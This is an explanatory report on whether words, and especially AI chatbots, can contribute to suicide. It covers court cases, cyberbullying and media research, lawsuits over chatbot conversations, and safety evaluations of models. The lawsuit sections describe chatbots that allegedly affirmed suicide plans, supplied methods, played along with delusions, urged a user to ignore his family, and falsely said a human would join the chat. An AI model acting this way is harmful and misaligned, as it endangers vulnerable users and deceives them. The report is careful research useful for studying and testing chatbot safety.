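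The case can't show whether awareness saved King. Nobody knows what he would have done if he hadn't suspected the letter, and he had a great deal of what Klonsky and May call connectedness: a family, a faith, loyal friends and a cause that depended on him. The case does show that a person can see through manipulation and still be hurt by it without giving in, as King was. Measuring only whether targets comply would miss that harm.

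### Two criminal cases

*Commonwealth v. Carter* concerned the death of Conrad Roy, an 18-year-old who died by suicide in Massachusetts in 2014. He had a history of depression and had attempted suicide before. His girlfriend, Michelle Carter, was 17, and they conducted most of their relationship by text and phone. She had at times urged him to get help, but in his last weeks she pressed him to kill himself.

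A judge convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. The judge held her responsible for Roy's death because of a phone call during the attempt, not her earlier messages alone, which was a narrower basis than most news coverage suggested. Roy had broken off the attempt in fear, and Carter told him to resume and then failed to call for help. The main evidence of what she said was a message she later sent to a friend.

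If the judge's account is right, Carter's words reached Roy while he was wavering. A ringing phone can interrupt a crisis when someone is that ambivalent, but here the phone had the opposite effect. Roy also knew what Carter wanted him to do. Unlike King, who could discount the pressure on him because it came from an enemy, Roy trusted the person pressuring him. Two cases can't settle whether trust matters more than awareness, but they give a reason to ask who a message seems to come from as well as whether its target understands it.

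*State v. Melchert-Dinkel* did involve deception. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse in Minnesota, sought out suicidal people online while posing as a suicidal young woman. Two people died by suicide after corresponding with him, Mark Drybrough in England in 2005 and Nadia Kajouji in Canada in 2008. Minnesota law made it a crime to advise, encourage or assist a suicide. In 2014, the state's supreme court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging as violations of free speech but kept the ban on assisting. After further proceedings, only his conviction for assisting Drybrough's suicide stood.

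People have deliberately encouraged suicide using only text and speech, and in Carter's case a court found beyond reasonable doubt that this had caused a death. But Drybrough and Kajouji were suicidal before they met Melchert-Dinkel, as Roy was before Carter's final messages, so none of the three deaths shows words creating a wish to die in someone who had none. A conviction also doesn't prove that the person would otherwise have lived, since courts apply legal tests of causation and responsibility to a single death.

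### Cyberbullying

In larger groups, being the target of hostile words is associated with self-harm. The meta-analysis by John, Glendenning and colleagues (2018), *Self-Harm, Suicidal Behaviours, and Cyberbullying in Children and Young People*, compared young people who had been cyberbullied with those who had not. Victims had 2.35 times the odds of self-harm, 2.15 times the odds of suicidal thoughts and 2.57 times the odds of a suicide attempt. If 2.5% of those who had not been cyberbullied had attempted suicide, for example, the last figure would mean that about 6% of victims had.

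These are correlations, mostly from surveys that measured bullying and self-harm at the same time. Depressed teenagers may attract bullies, or remember more of what bullies said. Troubled homes could lead to both bullying and self-harm, and children who are bullied online often face the same bullies at school.

A study of twins removes some of these doubts. Fisher, Moffitt and colleagues (2012), in *Bullying victimisation and risk of self harm in early adolescence*, looked at 162 pairs of British twins in which one twin had been frequently bullied and the other had not. Thirteen of the bullied twins had self-harmed by age 12, compared with 3 of their siblings. Twins share a home and at least half of their genetic variation, so family background alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the numbers are small, the true ratio between the two groups could plausibly be from 1.3 to 14, and the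 bullying was not only verbal.

One study in the review by Kirshenbaum and colleagues connects cyberbullying to the theories. In it, 497 disadvantaged young people answered questions at three points in time. Those who had experienced cyberbullying at the start felt less belonging later, and this was linked to suicidal ideation at the end, though not to attempts. Feeling like a burden did not connect cyberbullying to ideation in the same way. If the result holds up, online cruelty contributes to suicidal thinking by making young people feel alone, and something else must explain why a few of them act on it.

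### Harmful and protective media coverage

Media reports are a useful comparison because they aren't addressed to any particular reader and are rarely meant to cause harm. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, pooled studies of what happened after newspapers and broadcasters covered a celebrity's suicide. Suicides rose by 13% in the following weeks. Where reports had named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30%. The researchers found no clear effect from general reporting on suicide.

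The US records about 4,000 suicides a month, so a 13% rise there in one month would mean roughly 500 additional deaths that month. As with smoking and lung cancer, nobody could identify which deaths were the additional ones.

The timing makes reverse causation unlikely here, since a national suicide rate does not cause a film star's death. But the studies don't isolate the effect of the words, because people may be reacting to the loss itself and the studies don't show who read the coverage. O'Connor and Kirtley hypothesise that reports which glamorise suicide make vulnerable people more likely to act.

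Media stories can also help. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide. Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022) reviewed the randomised trials in *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation and help-seeking attitudes and intentions*. Among people with some existing vulnerability, reading or watching a story about someone who had overcome a suicidal crisis reduced suicidal ideation slightly, by about 0.22 standard deviations. The trials measured thoughts soon afterwards, so they can't show that such stories prevent deaths. But random assignment rules out most of the alternative explanations that complicate the cyberbullying research. The trials show that words alone can change how much people think about suicide, at least in the helpful direction, which researchers can ethically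 test.

### Can ten words do it?

The economist Bryan Caplan took the opposing view in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers with social impact. He was confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he added, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, agreed.

The remark has since become a reference point in debates about AI "superpersuasion", meaning persuasion far beyond what the most gifted humans achieve. Persuaders range from a competent car salesman, to a charismatic leader who can redirect people's lives, to a hypothetical system that could make anyone do anything by finding the right sentence. There are good reasons to doubt that such a system is possible. A chatbot learns little about the state of a person's brain from what they type, it can send back only words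 or sounds, and the person can close the laptop. Intelligence does not remove those limits, just as a brilliant chess player with half the pieces missing can lose to a mediocre one. Hypnotists also seem to depend on willing subjects.

These arguments are persuasive against the strong claim that for any person, at any time, some short message would make them take their own life. Caplan is probably right that this is false, and his own case would be enough to refute it. But the worry about chatbots requires only the weaker claim that messages over weeks or months raise the risk for some people at some times. One person who would be immune to a ten-word message is not evidence against this weaker claim.

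The two claims differ in three ways. First, "any person" includes people who have no wish to die, whereas the weak claim concerns people who may already be in pain, isolated and divided about living. A message that could never persuade someone with no wish to die may well sway someone who is already undecided. Second, "make" implies that the message is sufficient by itself, whereas a contributing cause needs other causes to have its effect. Third, ten words leave no time for a relationship to form, trust to build or the person's other contacts to fall away.

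Caplan accepts something very like the weak claim about news. Earlier in the same interview, he says that a psychologically normal person who follows a biased source for long enough will find it very hard not to absorb its outlook. He thinks recognising the bias is not enough because "it just requires so much mental effort" to keep correcting for it. Wiblin mentions that news organisations stopped describing teenage suicides graphically because there was evidence that such descriptions led to more of them. Both men can consistently doubt that a sentence can override a settled will to live while thinking that a steady stream of words can change people who recognise its influence. Someone who receives 50 replies a day from a companion chatbot will have read about 9,000 of them after six months.

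## Cases in which a chatbot was involved

Since 2023, relatives of several people who died by suicide have made public the conversations those people had with chatbots. The relatives describe roughly four kinds of conduct. A chatbot may have brought up death or self-harm itself, approved of what the user brought up, kept playing a character or feeding a delusion while the user was in danger, or replied kindly without getting the user any help. Several cases fit more than one of these descriptions.

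| Person | Chatbot | Length of use | How the case became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pierre" (a pseudonym), 30s, Belgium | Eliza, on the app Chai | Six weeks, to early 2023 | His widow spoke to a newspaper |
| Sewell Setzer III, 14, Florida | A Character.AI character | April 2023 to February 2024 | Lawsuit, October 2024 |
| Sophie Rottenberg, 29, New York | ChatGPT, playing a therapist | Autumn 2024 to February 2025 | Her mother, a journalist, told her story |
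| Adam Raine, 16, California | ChatGPT | September 2024 to April 2025 | Lawsuit, August 2025 |
| Zane Shamblin, 23, Texas | ChatGPT | October 2023 to July 2025 | Lawsuit, November 2025 |
| Alice Carrier, 24, Montreal | ChatGPT | 2023 to 2025 | Lawsuit, June 2026 |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 36, Florida | Gemini | August to October 2025 | Lawsuit, March 2026 |
| Mathias Habib, 15 | ChatGPT | About three months | Lawsuit, October 2026 |

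Many of the details come from lawsuit complaints, which give one side's account before any court has tested it. In a few cases, journalists have read the conversations, which are much better evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but not of how those messages affected the user.

### Raising the subject

If the allegations about Mathias Habib hold up, his death is the hardest to explain without the chatbot. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the legal organisations behind the suit, announced it on 16 October and alleges that ChatGPT led Habib, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that gave him a hopeless view of life and death. By its account, he was a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems, and police found no family or emotional cause for his death. The chatbot would then have created the hopelessness described in Klonsky and May's theory, rather than deepening hopelessness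 he already felt.

These are strong claims to base on a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, which includes no reply from OpenAI. "No history" can only mean no history that his family and the police knew of, and some people who attempt suicide give no warning. "Unprompted" is also hard to judge from a summary, because a model continues whatever conversation it is in, and a teenager can steer it toward dark subjects without mentioning death. Unusually, the full transcript in this case could settle much of the argument, because it would show who raised each subject.

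Kentucky's attorney general makes similar allegations about Character.AI in a suit filed in January 2026. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes passages that became public in October, all from chats in 2025. One chatbot insulted a user who was worried about their weight and encouraged them to starve themselves. Another encouraged a user who was already thinking about self-harm. In a third case, a user emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 to report a chatbot that had mocked them as mentally ill and urged them to kill themselves.

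The suit states that some of these users were children but does not give their ages, and the excerpts leave out the earlier conversations. Character.AI users write the characters' descriptions, so a hostile reply may come from a character that somebody built to be hostile, though a distressed child would still have received it. The email is the best of this evidence because the user wrote it at the time and not for a lawsuit. Character.AI has since restricted open-ended chats for minors and added crisis tools, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour.

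### Approving what the user raised

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. According to his parents' complaint, summarised in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025), he told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts in December. His parents allege that over the following months it gave him information about methods, helped him hide the signs of an earlier attempt, advised him not to tell them about it, and helped him write a note. Some of its replies offered crisis resources, but many did not.

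OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also cited his statements to ChatGPT that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and objected in particular to the argument that Adam had broken the terms of use.

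Both sides cite counts. According to the complaint, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. These counts are weak evidence of harm, because a reply that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, and a chatbot usually writes far more than its user. OpenAI cites 100 referrals, but a conversation can contain that many and still do harm between them. The more informative figure is the 377 messages that OpenAI's own systems classed as self-harm content. The company therefore had software that could recognise the danger, and the family alleges that OpenAI let the conversations continue anyway.

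In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complains that the family quoted selectively from the chats. The company gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. Selective quotation is a fair worry, but what ChatGPT wrote when Adam was wavering matters most, even if its messages over the seven months were reassuring on average.

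Alice Carrier, a web developer, first used ChatGPT to fix problems with computers and game consoles, and a year later she was asking it what to do about suicidal thoughts. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that, according to her mother's suit, ChatGPT at first referred her to crisis lines and emergency services. After updates that made it sound more human, it allegedly criticised her partner, told her her feelings were valid and encouraged her to keep chatting. She mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, and her mother says OpenAI's systems never passed the conversations to a person.

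When Carrier told ChatGPT that crisis lines were no help, it allegedly agreed, as a sycophantic model would. She may have been right about the lines she had tried, but agreeing with her closed off a source of help when the reply could have suggested another. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the version she used is no longer available. This response does not establish whether the allegations about that version are true.

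Zane Shamblin's case provides some of the best evidence of what a chatbot wrote. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera (2025), reporting for CNN, reviewed nearly 70 pages of messages from his last hours and excerpts from thousands more. Shamblin too began by using ChatGPT for homework, in October 2023. When he mentioned in January 2024 that he had talked to his father about finding a therapist, ChatGPT praised his father and encouraged him to go ahead. His parents say things changed in late 2024, after OpenAI released a model that used details from past conversations. By the following summer, according to their suit, he was using AI apps from 11 a.m. to 3 a.m.

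He first hinted at suicidal thoughts on 2 June 2025. ChatGPT's reply praised his openness at length and, much further down, gave the number of a crisis line. That month he stopped answering his family, and his father asked the police to check on him. The next day he asked ChatGPT how soon he should reply to his parents' texts. It told him that he did not owe them a quick answer and praised him for silencing his phone.

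His final conversation, on the night of 24–25 July, lasted more than four and a half hours. ChatGPT mostly affirmed his plan to die. It occasionally suggested that he could still change his mind, but it gave a crisis number only near the end. He recalled that his cat had kept him from suicide when he was a teenager, but ChatGPT's reply did not use this as a reason for him to live.

Shamblin had a history of mental health problems, and he was isolated and out of work. He may have been pulling away from his family anyway. But the messages CNN read were clearly encouragement, and they arrived over several hours before he acted. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filings and had updated the model in October to respond better to distress.

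### Playing along

On Character.AI, Sewell Setzer III mostly talked with a character that another user had modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Their conversations were romantic and often sexual. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) shows that the character's replies depended on his wording. It tried to talk him out of suicide when he wrote about it openly, but urged him to come when he wrote about coming home to her. Their last exchange, on the day he died, used the language of coming home.

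This could have happened without anyone intending it. The model was continuing a love story, and the most likely reply to a lover who promises to come home is an invitation. Engineers had known for years that chatbots had difficulty with such indirect language. Before they founded Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas led work on a chatbot called Meena at Google. A former colleague told Barron that it was easy to get Meena to respond well to open talk of suicide, but hard to make it handle the indirect language that suicidal people often use.

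Tech Justice Law, which represents Sewell's parents, goes further and alleges that the system repeatedly steered him back to suicide. In the exchanges Barron describes, the conversation usually turned from suicide to romance within minutes. Barron also reports that in September 2023 a different character, playing a counsellor, suggested that Sewell talk to his family or friends or call a hotline. Sewell replied that the character did not understand.

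Character.AI expressed sympathy and said that its rules prohibited promoting self-harm. It also told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that someone, presumably Sewell, had used the app's editing feature to change some of the more graphic sexual replies. Most of the messages were unedited, and Roose got similar replies on his own account. In court the company argued that its chatbots' words are protected speech, and it later settled.

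Other things were going wrong in Sewell's life. He was in trouble at school, and a therapist had recently diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. His parents, who knew nothing about the chatbot, had taken his phone away a few days before he died. His mother later believed that he had been grieving for a companion. If so, part of the harm came from the strength of his attachment rather than from any particular message, and filtering the character's messages would not have prevented that part.

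Pierre, the Belgian man, was a health researcher with two young children. He became obsessed with climate change about two years before his death and came to think that only technology could solve it. The newspaper La Libre reports in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) that Eliza almost always went along with his reasoning and never contradicted him. Eliza also suggested that he loved it more than his wife and told him that his wife and children were dead. He offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save the planet.

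According to Belga News Agency, the chatbot did not try to dissuade Pierre from suicide. The founder of the company behind it said that the company was working on safety and that users who express suicidal thoughts now see a message about prevention services. A year before his death, long before he found Eliza, Pierre's wife had sent him to an emergency department during a crisis, but the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to keep him.

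Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) sets out a father's allegations about the death of his son, Jonathan Gavalas. Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for ordinary tasks such as help with writing. After he switched to its voice mode, it allegedly took on a persona he had not asked for, called him its husband and spoke as though it could influence real-world events. By late September he was carrying out armed "missions" to free it. The chatbot then allegedly told him he could leave his body and join it. He voiced doubts about dying and worried about his family, but it allegedly helped him prepare his goodbyes. He died on 2 October.

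Google replied that Gemini's messages had identified it as an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. Both accounts could be true. How the delusion started remains unproved. According to the suit, Gemini caused it, but a person who is becoming psychotic may also lead a chatbot to go along with beliefs he already holds, and the two can then reinforce each other. The same question applies to two more suits that Tech Justice Law announced in October 2026. The plaintiffs, who are both recovering, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic. Mariah Hill had longed to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works had wanted a reliable source of information.

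Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster who liked to see how far chatbots would go, deliberately set up a dangerous story with Erin, his companion on the platform Nomi. Dupré's *When a Man's AI Girlfriend Encouraged Him to Kill Himself* reports that he invented a love triangle in which another character murdered Erin. Speaking as if from the afterlife, the chatbot then encouraged him to kill himself so that they could be together, supplied methods, and pressed him when he expressed doubt.

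Nowatzki was never at risk, and he had brought the killing into the story himself. But the chatbot went from the fiction to giving him instructions about his actual life. When he suggested that the company show a hotline notice in such conversations, the company described moderation of that kind as censoring its AI's "language and thoughts". Most companies' replies in these cases express regret and promise improvement, but this company later defended its approach as teaching the AI to listen and care about the user.

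### Kindness without help

Sophie Rottenberg, a former public health policy analyst, used instructions from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* draws on a log of nearly 1,800 pages. When she disclosed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT replied that she was brave and gave her a six-step plan that included professional help, a safety plan and the 988 crisis line. This advice was sound, but her human therapist, her parents and her best friend still did not know that she was suicidal.

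The clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside read the log for NPR and thought that ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests but not to her state of mind. A therapist would have asked what the suicidal thoughts had been like that day, what had set them off, and why Rottenberg was hiding them from her own therapist. Whiteside saw shame in the conversations, and the chatbot never recognised or questioned it.

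Nothing so far looks like manipulation. The chatbot used no guilt and told no lies, except perhaps that it was her therapist, which she had asked for. It failed more obviously later, when it refused her first two requests to write a suicide note but complied with the third. OpenAI said its safeguards are designed to identify distress and handle harmful requests safely, and that it has continued to strengthen them.

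### What the users knew

All of these people apparently knew at first that they were using software. Raine and Shamblin first used ChatGPT for homework, and Shamblin was studying computer science. Carrier built websites for a living. Rottenberg had set up her chatbot therapist herself. Pierre told his wife that Eliza was a chatbot. When Shamblin first tried small talk, in November 2023, ChatGPT replied that it was just a computer program without feelings. Within about a year, he was chatting to it as if it were a friend.

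Sewell Setzer's beliefs are harder to determine. Roose writes that Sewell knew the character wasn't a real person, and the screen displayed a notice that everything the characters wrote was made up. But in his journal, Sewell wrote that the character loved him and was waiting for him. *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, 2024) includes an undated entry in which he wrote that he and the character both became depressed when they were apart. The journal is better evidence of his beliefs than the chats, since anyone playing a role writes as though the character were real. He may have known she wasn't real when he stopped to think about it and believed otherwise the rest of the time, or his beliefs may have changed over ten months.

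Part of the attraction for Pierre and Gavalas seems to have been that they were talking to a machine. Pierre thought that artificial intelligence would save the planet, so he wanted to talk to an AI. Gavalas allegedly believed that he was married to an AI and had to free it. If he did, Google's point that Gemini told him it was an AI carries little weight, because that reminder was consistent with his delusion. To challenge the delusion, Gemini would have had to tell him that it was not his wife, had no body to rescue and could not control events.

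There is very little evidence about people who suspected a chatbot of manipulation, and the best of it concerns Shamblin. In early July 2025, ChatGPT told him that a human was taking over the conversation. When he asked whether it could really do that, it replied that it couldn't and that the message appeared automatically. He kept using ChatGPT after learning that the message was false. The same promise appeared again on his last night. It was the message that pointed most directly to human help, and he already had good reason to disbelieve it.

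Earlier that night he had teased ChatGPT for seeming to hurry him along. He made clear he was joking, then answered its question. Perhaps he noticed the pressure and complied anyway, which would be a case of awareness failing to protect someone. But one joke from a man who had been drinking for hours is weak evidence of that.

In other cases, users were sceptical mainly of attempts to help them. Sewell dismissed the counsellor character, Carrier dismissed crisis lines, and Rottenberg's mother thinks her daughter found ChatGPT's long lists of advice easy to ignore. These users were still judging what they read, perhaps by whether it made them feel understood. A standard referral does worse by that measure than a reply that sounds like a friend.

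Nobody can tell from a chat log what the person privately suspected, because the log contains only what they typed, and people seldom tell a confidant that they are wondering about the confidant's motives. Hill and Works are alive and can describe what they noticed, although hindsight and a lawsuit may affect what they remember.

Nowatzki understood everything and came to no harm, but he had no wish to die, so we can learn little from his case about whether his understanding protected him. A message that Gemini sent in November 2024 is slightly more informative. Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using it for homework about ageing when it abruptly told him that he was worthless and should die. Google called the reply nonsensical and said that it violated its policies. Reddy knew that he was talking to a machine, had no relationship with it and did not do what it demanded. But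 he told CBS News that the message had scared him for more than a day, so recognising what it was did not prevent distress, as with the FBI's letter to King.

### How cases reach the public

Six of the eight deaths in the table became public through lawsuits. Before suing, relatives have to find the conversations, be alarmed by them, and decide to go to a lawyer. Finding them is often a matter of luck. Shamblin's parents learned of his conversations only because his roommate suggested, two months after his death, that they check, and Rottenberg's came to light when a friend asked to see her laptop. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, but unlike most families, theirs included a journalist who could make the case public.

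The public cases can't show how often chatbots do harm, or whether they harm more people than they help, because a family that never looks at the logs has no case to bring, and neither does someone whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend. The cases also resemble one another more than a random sample would. The same two legal organisations are behind the Setzer, Shamblin and Habib suits, and lawyers select and describe events to fit their claims. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks readers to reserve judgement because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. OpenAI is a defendant, but it is right about this, and the same caution applies to the passages it selects in its own defence.

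ChatGPT has so many users that some would talk to it shortly before dying by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. OpenAI reports more than 900 million people using it each week. If one in 10,000 of them died by suicide in a year, that would be 90,000 deaths, and many of those people would have used ChatGPT in their last days. Chance may explain why Shamblin had a conversation open that night, but it can't explain the content of the replies, including the chatbot's approval of his plan.

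### What would have happened otherwise

Pierre's widow is convinced that he would still be alive if he had never talked to Eliza, and a psychiatrist who treated him agrees. Rottenberg's mother believes that, without ChatGPT, more of her daughter's distress would have come out in her relationships with real people, and that Rottenberg might be alive today. OpenAI says just as firmly that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death. All these claims are about what would have happened without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

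Some of these accounts are more plausible than others. Rottenberg's mother describes a believable mechanism, since someone who has already confided in a chatbot may feel less need to tell a friend. But her daughter was deeply ashamed of her condition and might have told nobody. Pierre's widow and psychiatrist knew him well, but they also knew that he had died, which makes it harder to imagine another outcome.

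OpenAI's denial depends on what "caused" means. If Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, then ChatGPT did not start them, but it could still have deepened them or made him more likely to act on them. A history of suicidal thinking makes a chatbot less likely to be the whole explanation, but it also makes the user more vulnerable to what the chatbot writes.

The argument that a chatbot contributed is strongest for Shamblin, because journalists have read the messages, which approved of his plan, and he received them while he was still putting off the act. The argument is weakest for Rottenberg, because it rests mainly on conversations she might otherwise have had with other people. The argument for Habib could prove the strongest of the three, or fail, once the full transcript is public.

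## How often chatbots encourage self-harm

The public cases show that a chatbot can encourage a suicidal person, but not how often this happens. Estimating the danger requires knowing how many users are thinking about suicide, how often a chatbot responds by encouraging it, and how often such a reply leads to harm. OpenAI has published an estimate of the first for ChatGPT. Researchers have measured the second in tests and in a small, unusual collection of real conversations, but not across the ordinary users of any large chatbot, and nobody has measured the third.

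### How many users show suicidal thinking

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The count leaves out anyone who only hinted at suicide and may include some people who were writing fiction or worrying about a friend.

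This weekly share can't be compared directly with the 1.8% of US adults who reported in SAMHSA's survey that they had made a suicide plan in the past year. The yearly share of ChatGPT users who show these signs would be 0.15% if they were the same people every week, and 7.8% if they were different people each week. The estimate shows that a chatbot of this size talks to suicidal people all the time, but not whether ChatGPT's users are more suicidal than anyone else.

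OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) describes as comparable the rate of severe "reality distortion potential" in a study by Anthropic and the University of Toronto of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. That rate measures how conversations might distort a user's beliefs, not encouragement to self-harm. Nicholls and colleagues also warn that the definitions are broad, and that nobody can yet separate delusions caused by chatbots from those that merely coincide with using one.

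### Replies in real conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. All 19 logs showed signs of delusional thinking, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model. An AI model sorted the messages into 28 categories. Two of the researchers then read every message it had labelled as suicidal and confirmed that 69 were.

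After those 69 messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain 66.2% of the time. It discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time (about seven cases). One of the 19 users died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

The 10% rate can't be applied to ChatGPT as a whole, because Moore and colleagues were looking for people whom chatbots had harmed, and many of their participants came from a support group. The AI model that labelled the replies also made mistakes. In a sample that the researchers checked, it agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time, and with only seven cases, a few mislabelled replies would change the result a lot. Still, the logs show that chatbots encouraged self-harm more than once in real conversations with people in distress. Failing to intervene seems to have been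 much more common. In over 40% of cases, the chatbot neither discouraged self-harm nor mentioned outside help.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports far more reassuring results from an audit of a different chatbot, Ash, which Slingshot AI built for mental health support. The audit used a sample of 20,000 conversations. A separate system reads users' messages to Ash and shows a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk. An AI judge checked every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinical psychologists then reviewed conversations that the judge had flagged and the banner system had missed. They found three cases in which a user at risk had received no crisis resources. All three involved self-harm without intent to die, and none involved suicide risk. The three cases were 0.38% of the conversations that the judge had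 flagged, which implies that it flagged roughly 790.

Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. Their method can't count a conversation that both the judge and the banner system missed, so they call their failure rate a lower bound. The bigger limitation is that they counted conversations where crisis resources were missing, not ones where the chatbot encouraged self-harm, so a conversation in which the banner appeared beside a harmful reply would have passed.

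### Testing newer models on old conversations

Most of the conversations Moore and colleagues studied were with models that companies have since replaced, so Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of the same logs to newer models in *DelusionEval*. They gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They then took the user's next message from the original conversation, so every model received the same user messages. GPT-5.1 scored the replies.

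| Model | Replies that facilitated self-harm | Replies that discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations (mostly GPT-4o) | 7.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 37.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4.5% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (high reasoning) | 0.5% | 17.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.0% | 37.4% |

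"Facilitated" here means the reply offered methods or guidance, so a reply that only romanticised death might not count. The two columns also cover different conversations. The researchers selected one set in which the original chatbot had facilitated self-harm and another in which it had discouraged it.

GPT-4o facilitated self-harm less often when retested than in the original conversations. This is partly a selection effect, because a model that fails occasionally will not usually fail again at the same point. The retest also left out the memory features and company instructions that shaped the original replies. The fairest way to measure progress is therefore to compare GPT-5.4 with the retested GPT-4o. Facilitation fell from 3% with GPT-4o to zero with GPT-5.4, and discouragement rose from 30% to 70%.

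Zero in this table doesn't mean never. Each model wrote only about 200 replies in the conversations about facilitating self-harm. If a model fails with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent replies is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which is still about 5% when p = 3/n. So 200 replies without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 1.5%, and ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 replies. The real uncertainty is greater still, because the 200 replies all came from conversations with five people and so were not independent.

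The models' rates of discouraging self-harm ranged from 5.7% for the small Qwen3.5-9B to about 70% for GPT-5.4, even though they were answering identical messages. A low rate isn't always a failure, since not every message called for discouragement. When the researchers added another 350 messages from the original log before the conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

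### Tests with simulated users

Real logs are scarce and private, so most researchers test chatbots on simulated users. VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, is a typical example. One language model plays a person with a particular level of risk and way of disclosing it, and talks to the chatbot. A second model, the judge, scores the conversation against a rubric that reflects clinical practice in suicide prevention. The scores from many conversations go into a report card for the chatbot. To check the judge, licensed clinicians independently scored the same conversations with the same rubric. The report card measures how safely the chatbot behaved and doesn't show whether it would make a suicidal person feel better.

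*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users to study how risk develops during a conversation. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities, including depression and psychosis, with six aims, such as getting permission for something risky or having the chatbot romanticise suffering. Each of the resulting 30 users talked to each of nine models three times, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A judge model scored every turn on 13 kinds of risk.

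Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall risk and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok. Risk tended to build up over several turns, and it rose more steeply with simulated users who had mania or psychosis than with those who had depression.

Weilnhammer and colleagues describe how this can happen with a depressed user. The user expresses hopelessness, and the chatbot replies that withdrawing from people is understandable. The user feels understood, withdraws further and comes back more hopeless. The conversation can strengthen both the hopelessness and the loss of connection in Klonsky and May's theory without any single reply encouraging self-harm. A language model played the user, so it is uncertain whether real users respond like this. The researchers also designed the simulated users to stress-test chatbots, so we can use the scores to rank models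 but not to estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

Nicholls and colleagues tested much longer conversations. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed, withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. In December 2025, the team gave five models all, part or none of this conversation, followed by a new message from Lee. Human coders rated the 195 replies used in the comparison from 0 to 3 on several kinds of risk and safety.

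The models fell into two groups by average risk score. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.91, Gemini 3 Pro 1.60 and GPT-4o 1.51, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.26 and GPT-5.2 Instant 0.12. All except GPT-4o came out within four weeks of one another, so being newer doesn't by itself make a model safe. One of the 16 test messages expressed suicidal intent in veiled language. GPT-4o and Grok both responded by presenting death as something to welcome. When the researchers ran that test on Grok five more times, it affirmed the suicidal thoughts in four of them.

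The longer conversation made GPT-4o's replies much less safe, but it made Claude's and GPT-5.2's safer. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* gives examples of the safer replies. When Lee wanted a letter explaining his beliefs to his family, GPT-5.2 would not present them as true, but it offered to help him write that he was overwhelmed and couldn't cope alone. Claude urged him to stop and call someone he trusted.

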